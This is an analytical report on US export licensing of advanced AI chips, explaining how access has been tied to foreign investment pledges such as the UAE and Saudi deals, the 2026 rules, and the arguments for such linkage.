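# Trading access to AI chips for investment or political favor: the risks and the disclosure rules

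## How governments control AI chips, and what can be traded for access

Advanced AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. Data centers link thousands of them together to supply computing power, or compute. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips, and a few factories in East Asia, mainly those of Taiwan's TSMC, make them. Many buyers outside the United States need the US government's permission to get these chips, and since 2025 the government has tied some of that permission to investment pledges and payments. This practice, called linkage, makes access to controlled chips depend on something other than the security of the export.

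AI chips are scarce partly because only a limited number of production lines can make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that grants export licenses for the chips, takes this into account in its rules. When BIS loosened its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, it required that the exports not divert factory capacity from American customers. The text in the Federal Register also capped shipments of a given product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to users in the United States.

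Legal controls account for the rest of the scarcity. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains the controls on the grounds that a hostile state with enough compute could develop more effective weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage, and spread disinformation. US law also reaches many chips that never enter the United States, because BIS claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Together, the two kinds of scarcity make a license valuable. A company with a license can have chips that its rival cannot, which gives it a reason to offer something in return for one.

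### One application, from order to license

Suppose a chip maker in California has an order for 10,000 AI chips from a Malaysian-owned company that runs data centers near Kuala Lumpur. The chip maker starts with the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS rules on civilian goods with military uses. It looks up the chip on a control list and the destination on a country chart. For most goods, BIS explains in the EAR, the two together show whether a sale needs a license. Sales of AI chips to Malaysian companies have needed one since November 2026.

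The exporter files electronically, and a clock starts. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the chapter of the EAR on processing applications, the bureau has nine days to check the paperwork and either settle the matter itself or send the file to other departments. It looks at the chip, the intended use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence on them. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application they like. (The text still gives the same right to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999.)

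Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. Part 750 does not require this of a department that recommends approval, and a department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the application goes first to the Operating Committee, whose chair hears the departments and decides. The regulation allows 14 days for this, though BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* page gives 14 days as an average. A department that loses can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and then to the Export Administration Review Board, which the secretary of commerce chairs. Both bodies decide by vote. On paper, the president becomes involved only after that, if the head of a dissenting department, a cabinet-level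 official, appeals in writing.

The whole application process should take at most 90 days. It can take much longer, because the limit excludes time BIS spends negotiating conditions with the applicant, checking the buyer, or waiting for a foreign government to give assurances about how the buyer will use the goods.

If the government approves the application, the exporter receives an export license, which permits a particular export and may carry conditions. The license covers the items, uses and parties named in the application, up to a set quantity and dollar value, generally for four years. The Malaysian company might, for example, have to report regularly on how it uses the chips. The exporter must pass the conditions on in writing, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the license without notice. A buyer who has built a data center that relies on licensed chips therefore still depends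 on the US government's goodwill after the chips arrive, at least for spare parts and the next order.

Before denying a license, BIS must send the applicant a notice that gives the legal basis and names any changes that would allow the bureau to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to reply. Bargaining over terms is therefore a normal part of export licensing, but linking access to investment or political favor changes what is being bargained over.

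The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, 53 percent more than ten years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the number of positions on the bureau's licensing side rose from 217 to 218. Defense Department officials also told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licenses, and said those conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given or had no bearing on the transaction. That may be right, but the Defense officials learned of the removals only later, when they looked up the old licenses as precedents for new ones. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult before removing conditions.

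The law also does not require the interagency review to stay as it is. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives BIS its main powers, the U.S. Congress (2018) expressed only a "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with a 1995 executive order on the subject. The detailed steps come from that order and from BIS's own regulations, and the executive branch can rewrite both.

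### Exceptions and country groups

A license exception spares the buyer nearly all of this. BIS's *Part 740* defines it as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a license. The exporter certifies that the sale meets the conditions and then ships the goods. One exception covers goods for official use by US government agencies, and another covers replacement parts. BIS permits only a short list of exceptions for AI chips going to the country groups of greatest concern, and it can withdraw any of them without notice.

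BIS also grants trusted foreign customers "validated end-user" status. It vets a company once, and exporters can then ship to that company without applying each time. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS extended this status to data centers in October 2024, on condition that the host country's government also give security assurances. The status helps large buyers considerably, because one approval replaces many applications, any of which a department might oppose.

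Country groups are tables in the EAR that help determine which exceptions a destination can use and how strictly BIS reviews applications for it. Group A consists largely of members of the international arms-control arrangements. Group D holds countries that raise particular concerns, and its subgroup D:5, which includes China, lists the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS can move a country from one group to another, which affects every buyer there at once. In 2019, for instance, BIS placed Venezuela in stricter groups, and exporters to Venezuela lost several exceptions they had been using (BIS 2019).

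Moving to a less restricted country group is worth more to a buyer than any single license. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) listed the United Arab Emirates in group D for chemical and biological weapons and missile technology. The March 2021 table still did not include it in group A. By August 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* listed it in group A and no longer in any part of group D, although a footnote restricts one important exception to Emirati entities that BIS has approved by name. Saudi Arabia remained in group D. The general license requirement for AI chips covers parts of group D, so a country that leaves the group would seem to no longer face that requirement, unless another rule applies.

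License requirements for AI chips depend on where a company is headquartered as well as where it operates. Since November 2023, a company has needed a license wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, needs one. BIS reminded exporters of this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

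### The rules since 2022

BIS announced its first controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). China was the main target. Officials have since been considering how to treat other countries, partly because chips sold to them can end up in China.

In its last week, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country, but eased the requirements by country tier. Eighteen close allies and partners kept nearly unrestricted access, while countries under arms embargoes remained barred. Most countries were in between, with a cap on the total compute each could import, though companies that met security standards could exceed it. Exporters would generally have to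 comply from May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

They never had to, because that same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It promised a replacement but, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), did not fully establish what the new regime would be. The diffusion rule would have settled much of each country's access in advance, by formula. Without it, more depended on individual applications and talks between governments, where officials can offer access in exchange for something else.

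In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) widened that discretion by moving certain chips bound for China and Macau from a "presumption of denial", under which an application normally fails, to case-by-case review.

An interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026, closes a gap that BIS had left in the controls. In 2009, and again in 2014, the bureau took the view that selling computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent time on them in someone else's data center. Now an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies companies from D:5 countries or Macau with a significant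 volume of compute.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, which is small by the standards of AI training. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS left out the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

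The same rule added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia while its Malaysian competitor waits for a license. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Countries whose governments tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or be moved to a more restrictive country group. BIS also rescinded the diffusion rule.

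BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The formal procedure for licenses starts with career officials and moves upward, but policy can evidently start at the top, as anyone hoping to influence it will know.

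### Four kinds of exchange

People who want to obtain or sell chips can offer four different things. The examples below are invented so that the distinctions don't depend on disputed cases.

One thing a foreign government can offer for access to chips is matching investment, a commitment to fund AI infrastructure in the United States in proportion to the chips received. For example, if a foreign company wants 50,000 chips, its government might promise to fund a data center in Ohio as large as the one the company is building at home. Ohio gets construction work and tax revenue, the chip maker may sell two sets of chips, and the buyer gets its chips and a share of a business in Ohio. The best-known real example is the 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Whether such a deal is wise depends on whether the money would have come anyway, and on whether the promise won approval for an export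 that security reviewers would otherwise have stopped.

A payment to the state is simpler. For example, a chip maker might give the Treasury ten percent of its revenue from sales to a certain country in return for export licenses. Taxpayers gain, while the chip maker earns less or its customers pay more. This immediately raises a legal question, because a charge on exports looks much like an export tax. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve more shipments, regardless of who receives the chips.

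Pledges and payments are public conditions, meaning terms of access that benefit the state. Someone can consider them foolish or unlawful without believing that anyone is corrupt.

Access can also be traded for an official's private benefit. For example, while a license application is pending, an investor close to the buyer might purchase a stake in a company owned by the family of an official with a say in the decision. The family gains and the buyer may gain, but the public gets nothing. The purchase might still be innocent, and the license might be one that any honest official would have granted. It is very hard for outsiders to tell, because nobody writes the exchange down. Conflict-of-interest rules exist largely for this reason. They keep officials out of decisions in which they have an interest, so that no one has to prove their motives.

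Political access is the ability to reach and persuade decision makers through lobbying, donations, hospitality or personal ties. For example, a chief executive might donate to a project the president cares about, get a seat at dinner, and argue there that a proposed chip rule would only help Chinese competitors. The company gets a hearing, and the president gets money for the project and possibly good advice, since the argument may be correct. Much of this is lawful, and some of it helps governments learn what effects their rules have. The main concerns are who else the president heard from and whether the public can find out that the dinner took place.

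A buyer can use several of these at once. An investor could promise a data center in Ohio and also buy into the family company, and the announced benefit would then give everyone a respectable explanation for the license. An observer could not tell from evidence of the public bargain whether there was also a private one. Governments like to announce investments, but they do not announce private stakes, and license files are confidential.

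A fifth arrangement, in which a chip maker invests in its own customer, often comes up in the same conversations. It does not belong with the other four, because the chip maker is choosing what to do with its own money and products, and no official has given or withheld anything. Nvidia, for example, has held shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys its chips in bulk. The customer gets capital and the chip maker gets a buyer. Critics ask whether the sales would look as healthy without the chip maker's money, which is a fair question for shareholders and perhaps for competition authorities. If the customer wanted to put the chips in Malaysia, the export might still require a license.

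## What the United States has asked for in return for chips

The investment bargain with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) dates from President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The public knows its terms from short announcements by the two governments and from press reports that rely mostly on unnamed officials. These accounts differ on what the UAE owes, so the source of each claim matters.

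### The May 2025 agreement

In its four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the Commerce Department promised to support an AI data center in Abu Dhabi that would draw one gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It would be the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The two governments would also make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and would set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The framework mentions an Emirati program to invest in American digital infrastructure but gives no sum, no number of chips and no ratio between the two. The department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) adds that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would lead a group of companies investing in AI infrastructure in the UAE and abroad, including in the United States. G42's chairman,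 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's top national security official.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit, the UAE made a matching commitment: it would build, finance or invest in data centers in the United States that equal or exceed the Emirati ones in size and power. The White House presented this as part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework that the UAE had promised in March 2025, which also covers energy, semiconductors, biotechnology and manufacturing. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to stop US technology from leaking to third parties.

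The figures for how many chips the UAE may import come from press reports. Reuters, in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, cited unnamed sources saying that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. Bloomberg gave the same figure that October, in an article that Malaysia's The Star ran as *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, and added that a fifth would go to G42. Its sources said that an earlier American plan was for about 100,000 chips a year, and that some officials thought the United States had received too little for the increase, especially on China. When the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary in June 2025, it called the cap of 500,000 "reported", so it apparently had no official number either. It asked the department to set limits in computing power instead, because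 a fixed number of chips provides more of it every year.

Bloomberg's sources also described the matching terms differently from the White House. They said the UAE matches the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar, while the White House wrote of matching data centers by size and power. A government could meet one of these terms and fall well short of the other.

The $1.4 trillion is even harder to assess. It averages $140 billion a year over ten years. According to the White House, Emirati direct investment in the United States, meaning stakes that carry real influence over a business, stood at $35 billion in 2023. But in February 2026 the UAE Embassy, in *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East*, put Emirati investments in the country at more than $1 trillion, and in July BIS used the same figure and called it direct investment. The larger number presumably includes shares,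 bonds and property that Emirati state funds have held for years.

It is unclear whether those holdings count toward the pledge. The Circuit's *UAE expands U.S. investments amid disruptions from Iran war* (2026) described the $1.4 trillion as "planned and existing investments", and Semafor, a news site, reported that the framework also covers purchases from American companies. If the existing $1 trillion in holdings counts, the new money could be as little as $400 billion. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the UAE had not broken the pledge down into specific projects.

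### The licenses of 2025

The first licenses came nearly five months later, in the autumn of 2025, when BIS approved exports of several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The chips went to American customers with projects in the UAE, including the cloud company Oracle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). None were for G42. A US official told Bloomberg that the approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount in the United States, but would not disclose the value of the chips or the investment. Other sources said further licenses would depend partly on how the Emirati investment plans developed.

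This is the best evidence that linkage has affected actual licenses as well as announcements, but it is weak because the link to investment rests on anonymous sources. A Commerce Department spokesperson did not deny the link, saying only that the department was "fully committed" to the partnership. If the account is right, Oracle's access to the chips it needed depended on what Emirati investors did, even though those investors may have had no stake in Oracle's project.

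On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which are part of the Blackwell generation. For G42, this was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that press reports had implied. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and mentioned no investment condition, though it noted that the approvals followed American partnership agreements with both countries. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) welcomed the decision on behalf of the UAE and then immediately discussed Emirati investments in American data centers, energy and chip factories.

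According to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises*, Al Otaiba announced the delivery of the first chips in early May 2026, about a year after the original agreement.

### What a one-to-one match adds to an order

Suppose a buyer in the Gulf orders 100,000 GB300s. Nvidia does not publish prices for these chips, so this example assumes $40,000 each to keep the arithmetic simple. The order then costs $4 billion. The sums below change in proportion to the price.

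Under the dollar-for-dollar match that Bloomberg described, a buyer of $4 billion in chips must also invest $4 billion in the United States. It therefore needs $8 billion up front, which would rule out some smaller buyers. But the buyer owns whatever it gets for the second $4 billion, so the match costs it only the difference between what that money earns in the United States and what it would have earned in the buyer's preferred use.

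If the American project returns 8 percent a year and the alternative would have returned 10 percent, the buyer loses 2 percent of $4 billion, or $80 million a year, which is $800 per chip. Over five years, ignoring interest, the match adds $400 million to the cost of the order, a tenth of its price. If the American project loses half its value, the match adds $2 billion. If the buyer had planned to put $4 billion into American data centers anyway, the match adds nothing.

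That last case deserves some weight for a country like the UAE, which already invests heavily in the United States. The match therefore costs the buyer least when it brings the United States the least new money.

The White House's wording makes the obligation larger. If buildings, power equipment and networking cost half as much as the chips (another assumption), the buyer's data center at home costs $6 billion. An equally large and powerful one in Ohio costs about the same, so the match grows from $4 billion to about $6 billion. The second data center also needs its own 100,000 chips, so Nvidia sells twice as many.

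Under the dollar-for-dollar version, by contrast, the buyer might be able to invest in an existing company. The Business Council's list of Emirati investments includes a $1.375 billion funding round for Crusoe, an American data center start-up, which Mubadala Capital of Abu Dhabi co-led with an American firm. It is unclear from the official statements whether the round would count toward the match, or whether only the Emirati share would.

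If the UAE bought 500,000 chips every year at the same assumed price, it would spend $20 billion a year and owe another $20 billion a year in matching investment. After ten years the matching investment would total $200 billion, a seventh of the $1.4 trillion the UAE has promised. Most of the $1.4 trillion does not depend on how many chips the UAE receives, though the two promises usually appear together.

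### The draft rule of early 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered applying the Gulf model to the rest of the world. On February 26 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal rules before publication, listed a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on its website. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would require companies to get permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, regardless of destination.

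Two news agencies, Reuters and Bloomberg, reported what buyers would have owed. Alper and Nellis of Reuters based their report on a document they had seen. Bloomberg's report, which Durán summarized for the Australian outlet Capital Brief, gave chip quantities in GB300s.

| Size of installation | Alper and Nellis (Reuters) | Durán (from Bloomberg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 chips | Might still need a license. To be exempt, the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that stops them from joining a larger cluster | A fairly simple review |
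| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government | Clearance in advance, perhaps with disclosure of the business model or site visits |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export control officials as well | As for the tier below |
| Above 200,000 | Investment in US AI data centers or security guarantees | Only for allies that make strict security commitments and matching investments, where one company owns the chips in one country |

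The two accounts differ in the last row on whether investment was required. Reuters wrote of investment *or* security guarantees, which would have let a government offer inspections instead of investing. In Bloomberg's version, it had to provide both. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, also read the reports that way and concluded that an order of that size would in effect require investment in the United States. Bloomberg found no ratio of investment to chips in the draft, so even a willing government could not have worked out how much to invest.

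Either way, few buyers would have reached the top tier, because 200,000 chips cost $8 billion at the assumed price of $40,000 each. Below that level, the draft would have required information, inspections and promises between governments, which are conventional terms for a security control. More broadly, the draft would have required permission even for sales to close allies, which the Biden administration's diffusion rule had largely exempted. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the diffusion rule never required buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure.

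Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could help stop chips from reaching China. He also thought its worldwide scope suggested that the administration wanted leverage over allies. In a statement on March 5, the Commerce Department called the Gulf deals "historic" and confirmed internal discussions about "formalizing that approach", but said the result would be nothing like the diffusion rule.

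Eight days later, on March 13, the department withdrew the draft. Freifeld (2026), in *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*, reported that the government's posting gave no reason. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration, and people who knew the draft thought it quite burdensome. In a statement quoted in another version of Freifeld's story, a serving official said that the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft." Bloomberg Government, in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), reported that an official called the discussions preliminary.

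*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that on July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule and would write other rules instead. The draft would at least have put the investment condition into a regulation that every government could read. After its withdrawal, the United States continued to negotiate investment with one country at a time.

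### The UAE rule of July 2026

Four days before Kessler's testimony, BIS gave the UAE the most generous terms of any Gulf country. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, took effect on July 10, 2026, without a public comment period.

The UAE's move from country group D to A:5, a subgroup of close partners, would by itself have ended the license requirement for AI chips. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name but exempted a list of approved recipients. As the law firm Covington explains, companies in most countries outside group D could receive the chips without a license that summer, but a private Emirati company could do so only if it was on the list.

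The list is Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations, and it has three parts:

- Government agencies of the UAE, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned corporations do not qualify, nor do government contractors.
- Two Emirati companies: Group 42 Holding, which is G42's legal name, together with G42 Cloud Technology; and Core42 Technology Projects, a related company known as Core42.
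- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

The government agencies and the American companies can also use a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for the oil and nuclear industries. G42 and Core42 get AI chips only. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment firm, is not on the list, though BIS wrote that it would favorably review license applications involving the firm.

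BIS set no limit on how many chips an approved recipient may import. The new rule includes neither the reported ceiling of 500,000 a year nor the one-fifth share for G42. The October and November approvals were licenses and had their own limits. Under the new rule, exporters still need a license if they know the chips are for a Chinese-headquartered company or for certain military uses.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS promised to judge each applicant on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability and record in complying with export rules. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which may review any ordinary license application, have no stated role in this process. BIS did not include investment in the United States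 among the criteria.

BIS attached an unusual condition to its approval of the two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. It wrote in its explanation of the rule that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, they will have to apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. G42 might only have to register a new parent company in Delaware, or it might have to move its headquarters or sell a controlling stake to Americans. Elsewhere in the export rules, BIS looks at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so the case that registration alone would be enough is weak, but nothing rules it out.

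The binding text is also stricter than the explanation. According to a note in the supplement, the approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note has no exception for companies that have become American by then, so on a literal reading, G42 could reorganize as a US company and still need BIS to act before the deadline. BIS would probably act, or treat the new company as one of the American firms that can apply for approval. But the wording leaves the decision to BIS, which keeps some leverage over G42 in the meantime.

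The UAE's commitment to matching investment appears in a press release, not in the rule. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), released the same day as the rule, BIS announced that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its investment promises, including the promise "to make matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The closest statement in the rule is that access to chips would not compromise "U.S. digital infrastructure buildout".

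If Emirati investment in Ohio falls behind schedule, an exporter who ships chips to G42 still complies with the rule, and G42's approval does not lapse. In October 2025 an official could hold back the next batch of licenses until the investment plans looked solid. Officials can no longer do this for approved recipients, because the July rule exempts them from needing a license. BIS could still amend the list, and it can let G42's approval expire in April. But removing Amazon or the Emirati armed forces from the list because an Abu Dhabi fund had invested too little would be far more drastic than delaying licenses, and it is hard to imagine any administration doing so.

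In explaining the change, BIS cited investment but also the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its export controls, and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran. Nobody can tell from the official texts how much investment mattered. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the UAE's new country group in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in August. According to Warren, the UAE is the only A:5 country that belongs to none of the multilateral export control arrangements.

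BIS also estimated that exporters would file about 50 fewer license applications a year under the rule, for a total saving of 25 hours and $950.

### Whether anyone has checked the pledges

The working group that the United States and the UAE promised in May 2025 has met, and UAE Preferred, a website that promotes Emirati investment, published an account of one meeting. The account describes the group as a place to agree on export controls, investment screening and the other protections "needed to unlock advanced AI chip exports to the UAE". These topics are mostly about security, and the account includes no tally of investments.

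The most official review of the money took place in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the Emirati official responsible for the economic framework. They went over a progress report that, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), put the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets". The embassy did not name the targets or the amounts. Ambassador Al Otaiba repeated the claim in a letter of October 19, 2026, which listed projects and dollar figures. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that he still did not disclose the targets or show how the listed projects added up to the "hundreds of billions of dollars" in the letter.

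The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council has a firmer number. By its count, Semafor reported, the two countries announced more than $100 billion in investment and trade deals in the year after Trump's visit. That total includes trade and covers announcements, not money spent, yet it is still below the $140 billion that an even schedule would require in the first year. If the UAE was well ahead of its targets, as claimed, either the targets started low or the officials were counting other things. UAE Preferred also mentions its own investment tracker in *UAE Perspectives*, but the site exists to promote the investments.

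None of this shows that the UAE has broken its word. Its state funds are investing in American AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But outsiders can't check whether it has kept its word, because the only document that compares targets with results is the report that Lutnick and Al Mubarak discussed in private. The matching commitment is even harder to check, since no one has published a count of the data centers or dollars on either side of it.

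There is also little record of enforcement. The official announcements of the UAE deal and the July rule include no penalty for missing the investment targets. The only reported case of the United States withholding anything is the delay before the October 2025 licenses, and Emirati officials complained at the time about slow American approvals. In August 2026 Senator Warren sent Lutnick seven questions about the UAE rule, covering security reviews, smuggling and China, but she did not ask whether the UAE had made the investments.

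### Other countries

Saudi Arabia has accepted a similar but looser arrangement. During the same trip in May 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Saudi Arabia announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States, starting with deals in energy, defense, technology and infrastructure. The White House's November *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Saudi partnership described the agreements signed that month as building on this commitment. Within days of those agreements, the United States approved chips for Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions. Alper and Nellis reported that the administration had also required assurances from the Saudi government before the country could buy advanced chips.

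Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion and received chips in the same year, and Reuters treated both Gulf deals as cases where the buyer's country had agreed to invest. But the White House described a matching formula only for the UAE. Without one for Saudi Arabia, it is hard to tell how much of the $600 billion, if any, the country promised in order to get chips. The White House also credited Trump's trip with $1.2 trillion in agreements with Qatar, but did not connect that sum to chips. For some sales to China, the administration has asked for a share of the chip makers' revenue instead of investment.

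The United States may offer other governments the terms it gave the United Arab Emirates. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template if the United States extends comparable treatment to more countries in the Gulf or elsewhere. Warren ended her questions to Lutnick by asking which countries BIS plans to add to A:5 next.

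## The case for tying chip access to investment

The Gulf model has already spread to another country. The United States will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (November 23, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's new term for AI.) The announcement mentions the economic agreement that Trump reached with Qatar in 2025, which the department values at $1.2 trillion or more and which includes Qatari investment in the United States. But it does not name any investment that Qatar must make to get the chips.

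The administration and the Gulf governments defend such deals. So do some analysts who favor bargaining with chips, though they would often ask for something other than money. Their arguments are separate, so a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

### Chips as leverage

Gulf states want chips that, for now, only American designers can supply in large numbers. Permission to buy them is worth a great deal to those states, and Washington gives that value away if it asks for nothing in return. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, made this case in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025). They judged that the United States probably had more leverage than it would have again for years.

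They also explained that the leverage can outlast delivery because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. A buyer with 100,000 of them needs 20,000 to 33,000 new ones a year to maintain that number, and a government that can refuse those replacements can still threaten to do so. The July 2026 rule weakened this leverage over the UAE because approved recipients no longer need a license for each order.

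The argument also depends on the buyer having no alternative supplier. Pablo Chavez, who is broadly sympathetic to the Gulf deals, doubts that this will last. In *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he warned that China's chips and cloud services are improving quickly and that the time for such partnerships may be running out. The United States therefore has reason to bargain soon, but also to avoid asking for too much.

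Even if the leverage is real, the United States may have better uses for it than securing investment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put security guarantees first, above all limits on Gulf investment in China's AI and chip industries. They then listed an end to joint military exercises with China, the closure of any suspected Chinese military facilities in the UAE, less Huawei equipment in Gulf phone networks, better access for US forces, and support in UN votes. A negotiator who uses up goodwill to get a data center in Ohio may have less left for seeking these concessions. To justify asking for investment, the administration needs to show that investment would achieve something the other concessions would not.

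### Keeping compute in the United States

The administration argues that matching investment keeps AI infrastructure from moving abroad. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) presents the matching commitment as part of a plan to ensure American "dominance in AI" while supplying a strategic partner.

The Biden administration had the same worry. Its diffusion rule, as Alper and Nellis noted, also sought to keep much of the data center construction in the United States, but it used caps. A trusted American company could have put up to 7 percent of its computing power in any one country in a broad group that included the Gulf states. A matching requirement sets a ratio instead of a cap, so the foreign data centers can be as large as the buyer likes if the American ones grow in proportion.

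As long as the United States starts with more than half of the world's compute, a one-to-one match slows the decline in its share but can't stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has 70 of the world's 100 units of compute and the UAE adds 10. Without a match, the American share falls to 64 percent. With one, the United States has 80 of 120 units, or 67 percent, which makes up about half of the loss.

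Even this result assumes that nobody would have built the American data center without the deal, and that there are enough chips for both data centers. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with a policy based on chips being scarce. If chip factories are already at full capacity, the chips for the matching data center must come from another customer's order, possibly another American company's. Emirati money would then do more good paying for other things that hold up construction, such as power supply.

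### Foreign money for American data centers

Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy at the National Security Council and now advises Cisco, has said he does not know how the United States wins the AI race without "partners who have massive capital, ready access to energy" and a wish to reinvest in America. The UAE Embassy quotes him in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Cisco has a stake in the argument because it is working with G42 on the Abu Dhabi campus, but McGurk is right that data centers are expensive and that Gulf funds have money to invest.

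Some Emirati money is already in American AI. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives two large examples. In September 2024, MGX launched a data center fund with Microsoft, BlackRock and another American firm that could invest up to $100 billion. In January 2025, MGX joined Stargate, OpenAI's plan to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States.

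Both commitments came before the matching agreement of May 2025. They show that Emirati funds are willing to finance American data centers and suggest that the funds would have kept doing so without a deal on chips. MGX may have invested early partly to win goodwill for later chip purchases, in which case informal linkage was already attracting investment. I know of no public evidence that settles whether it did.

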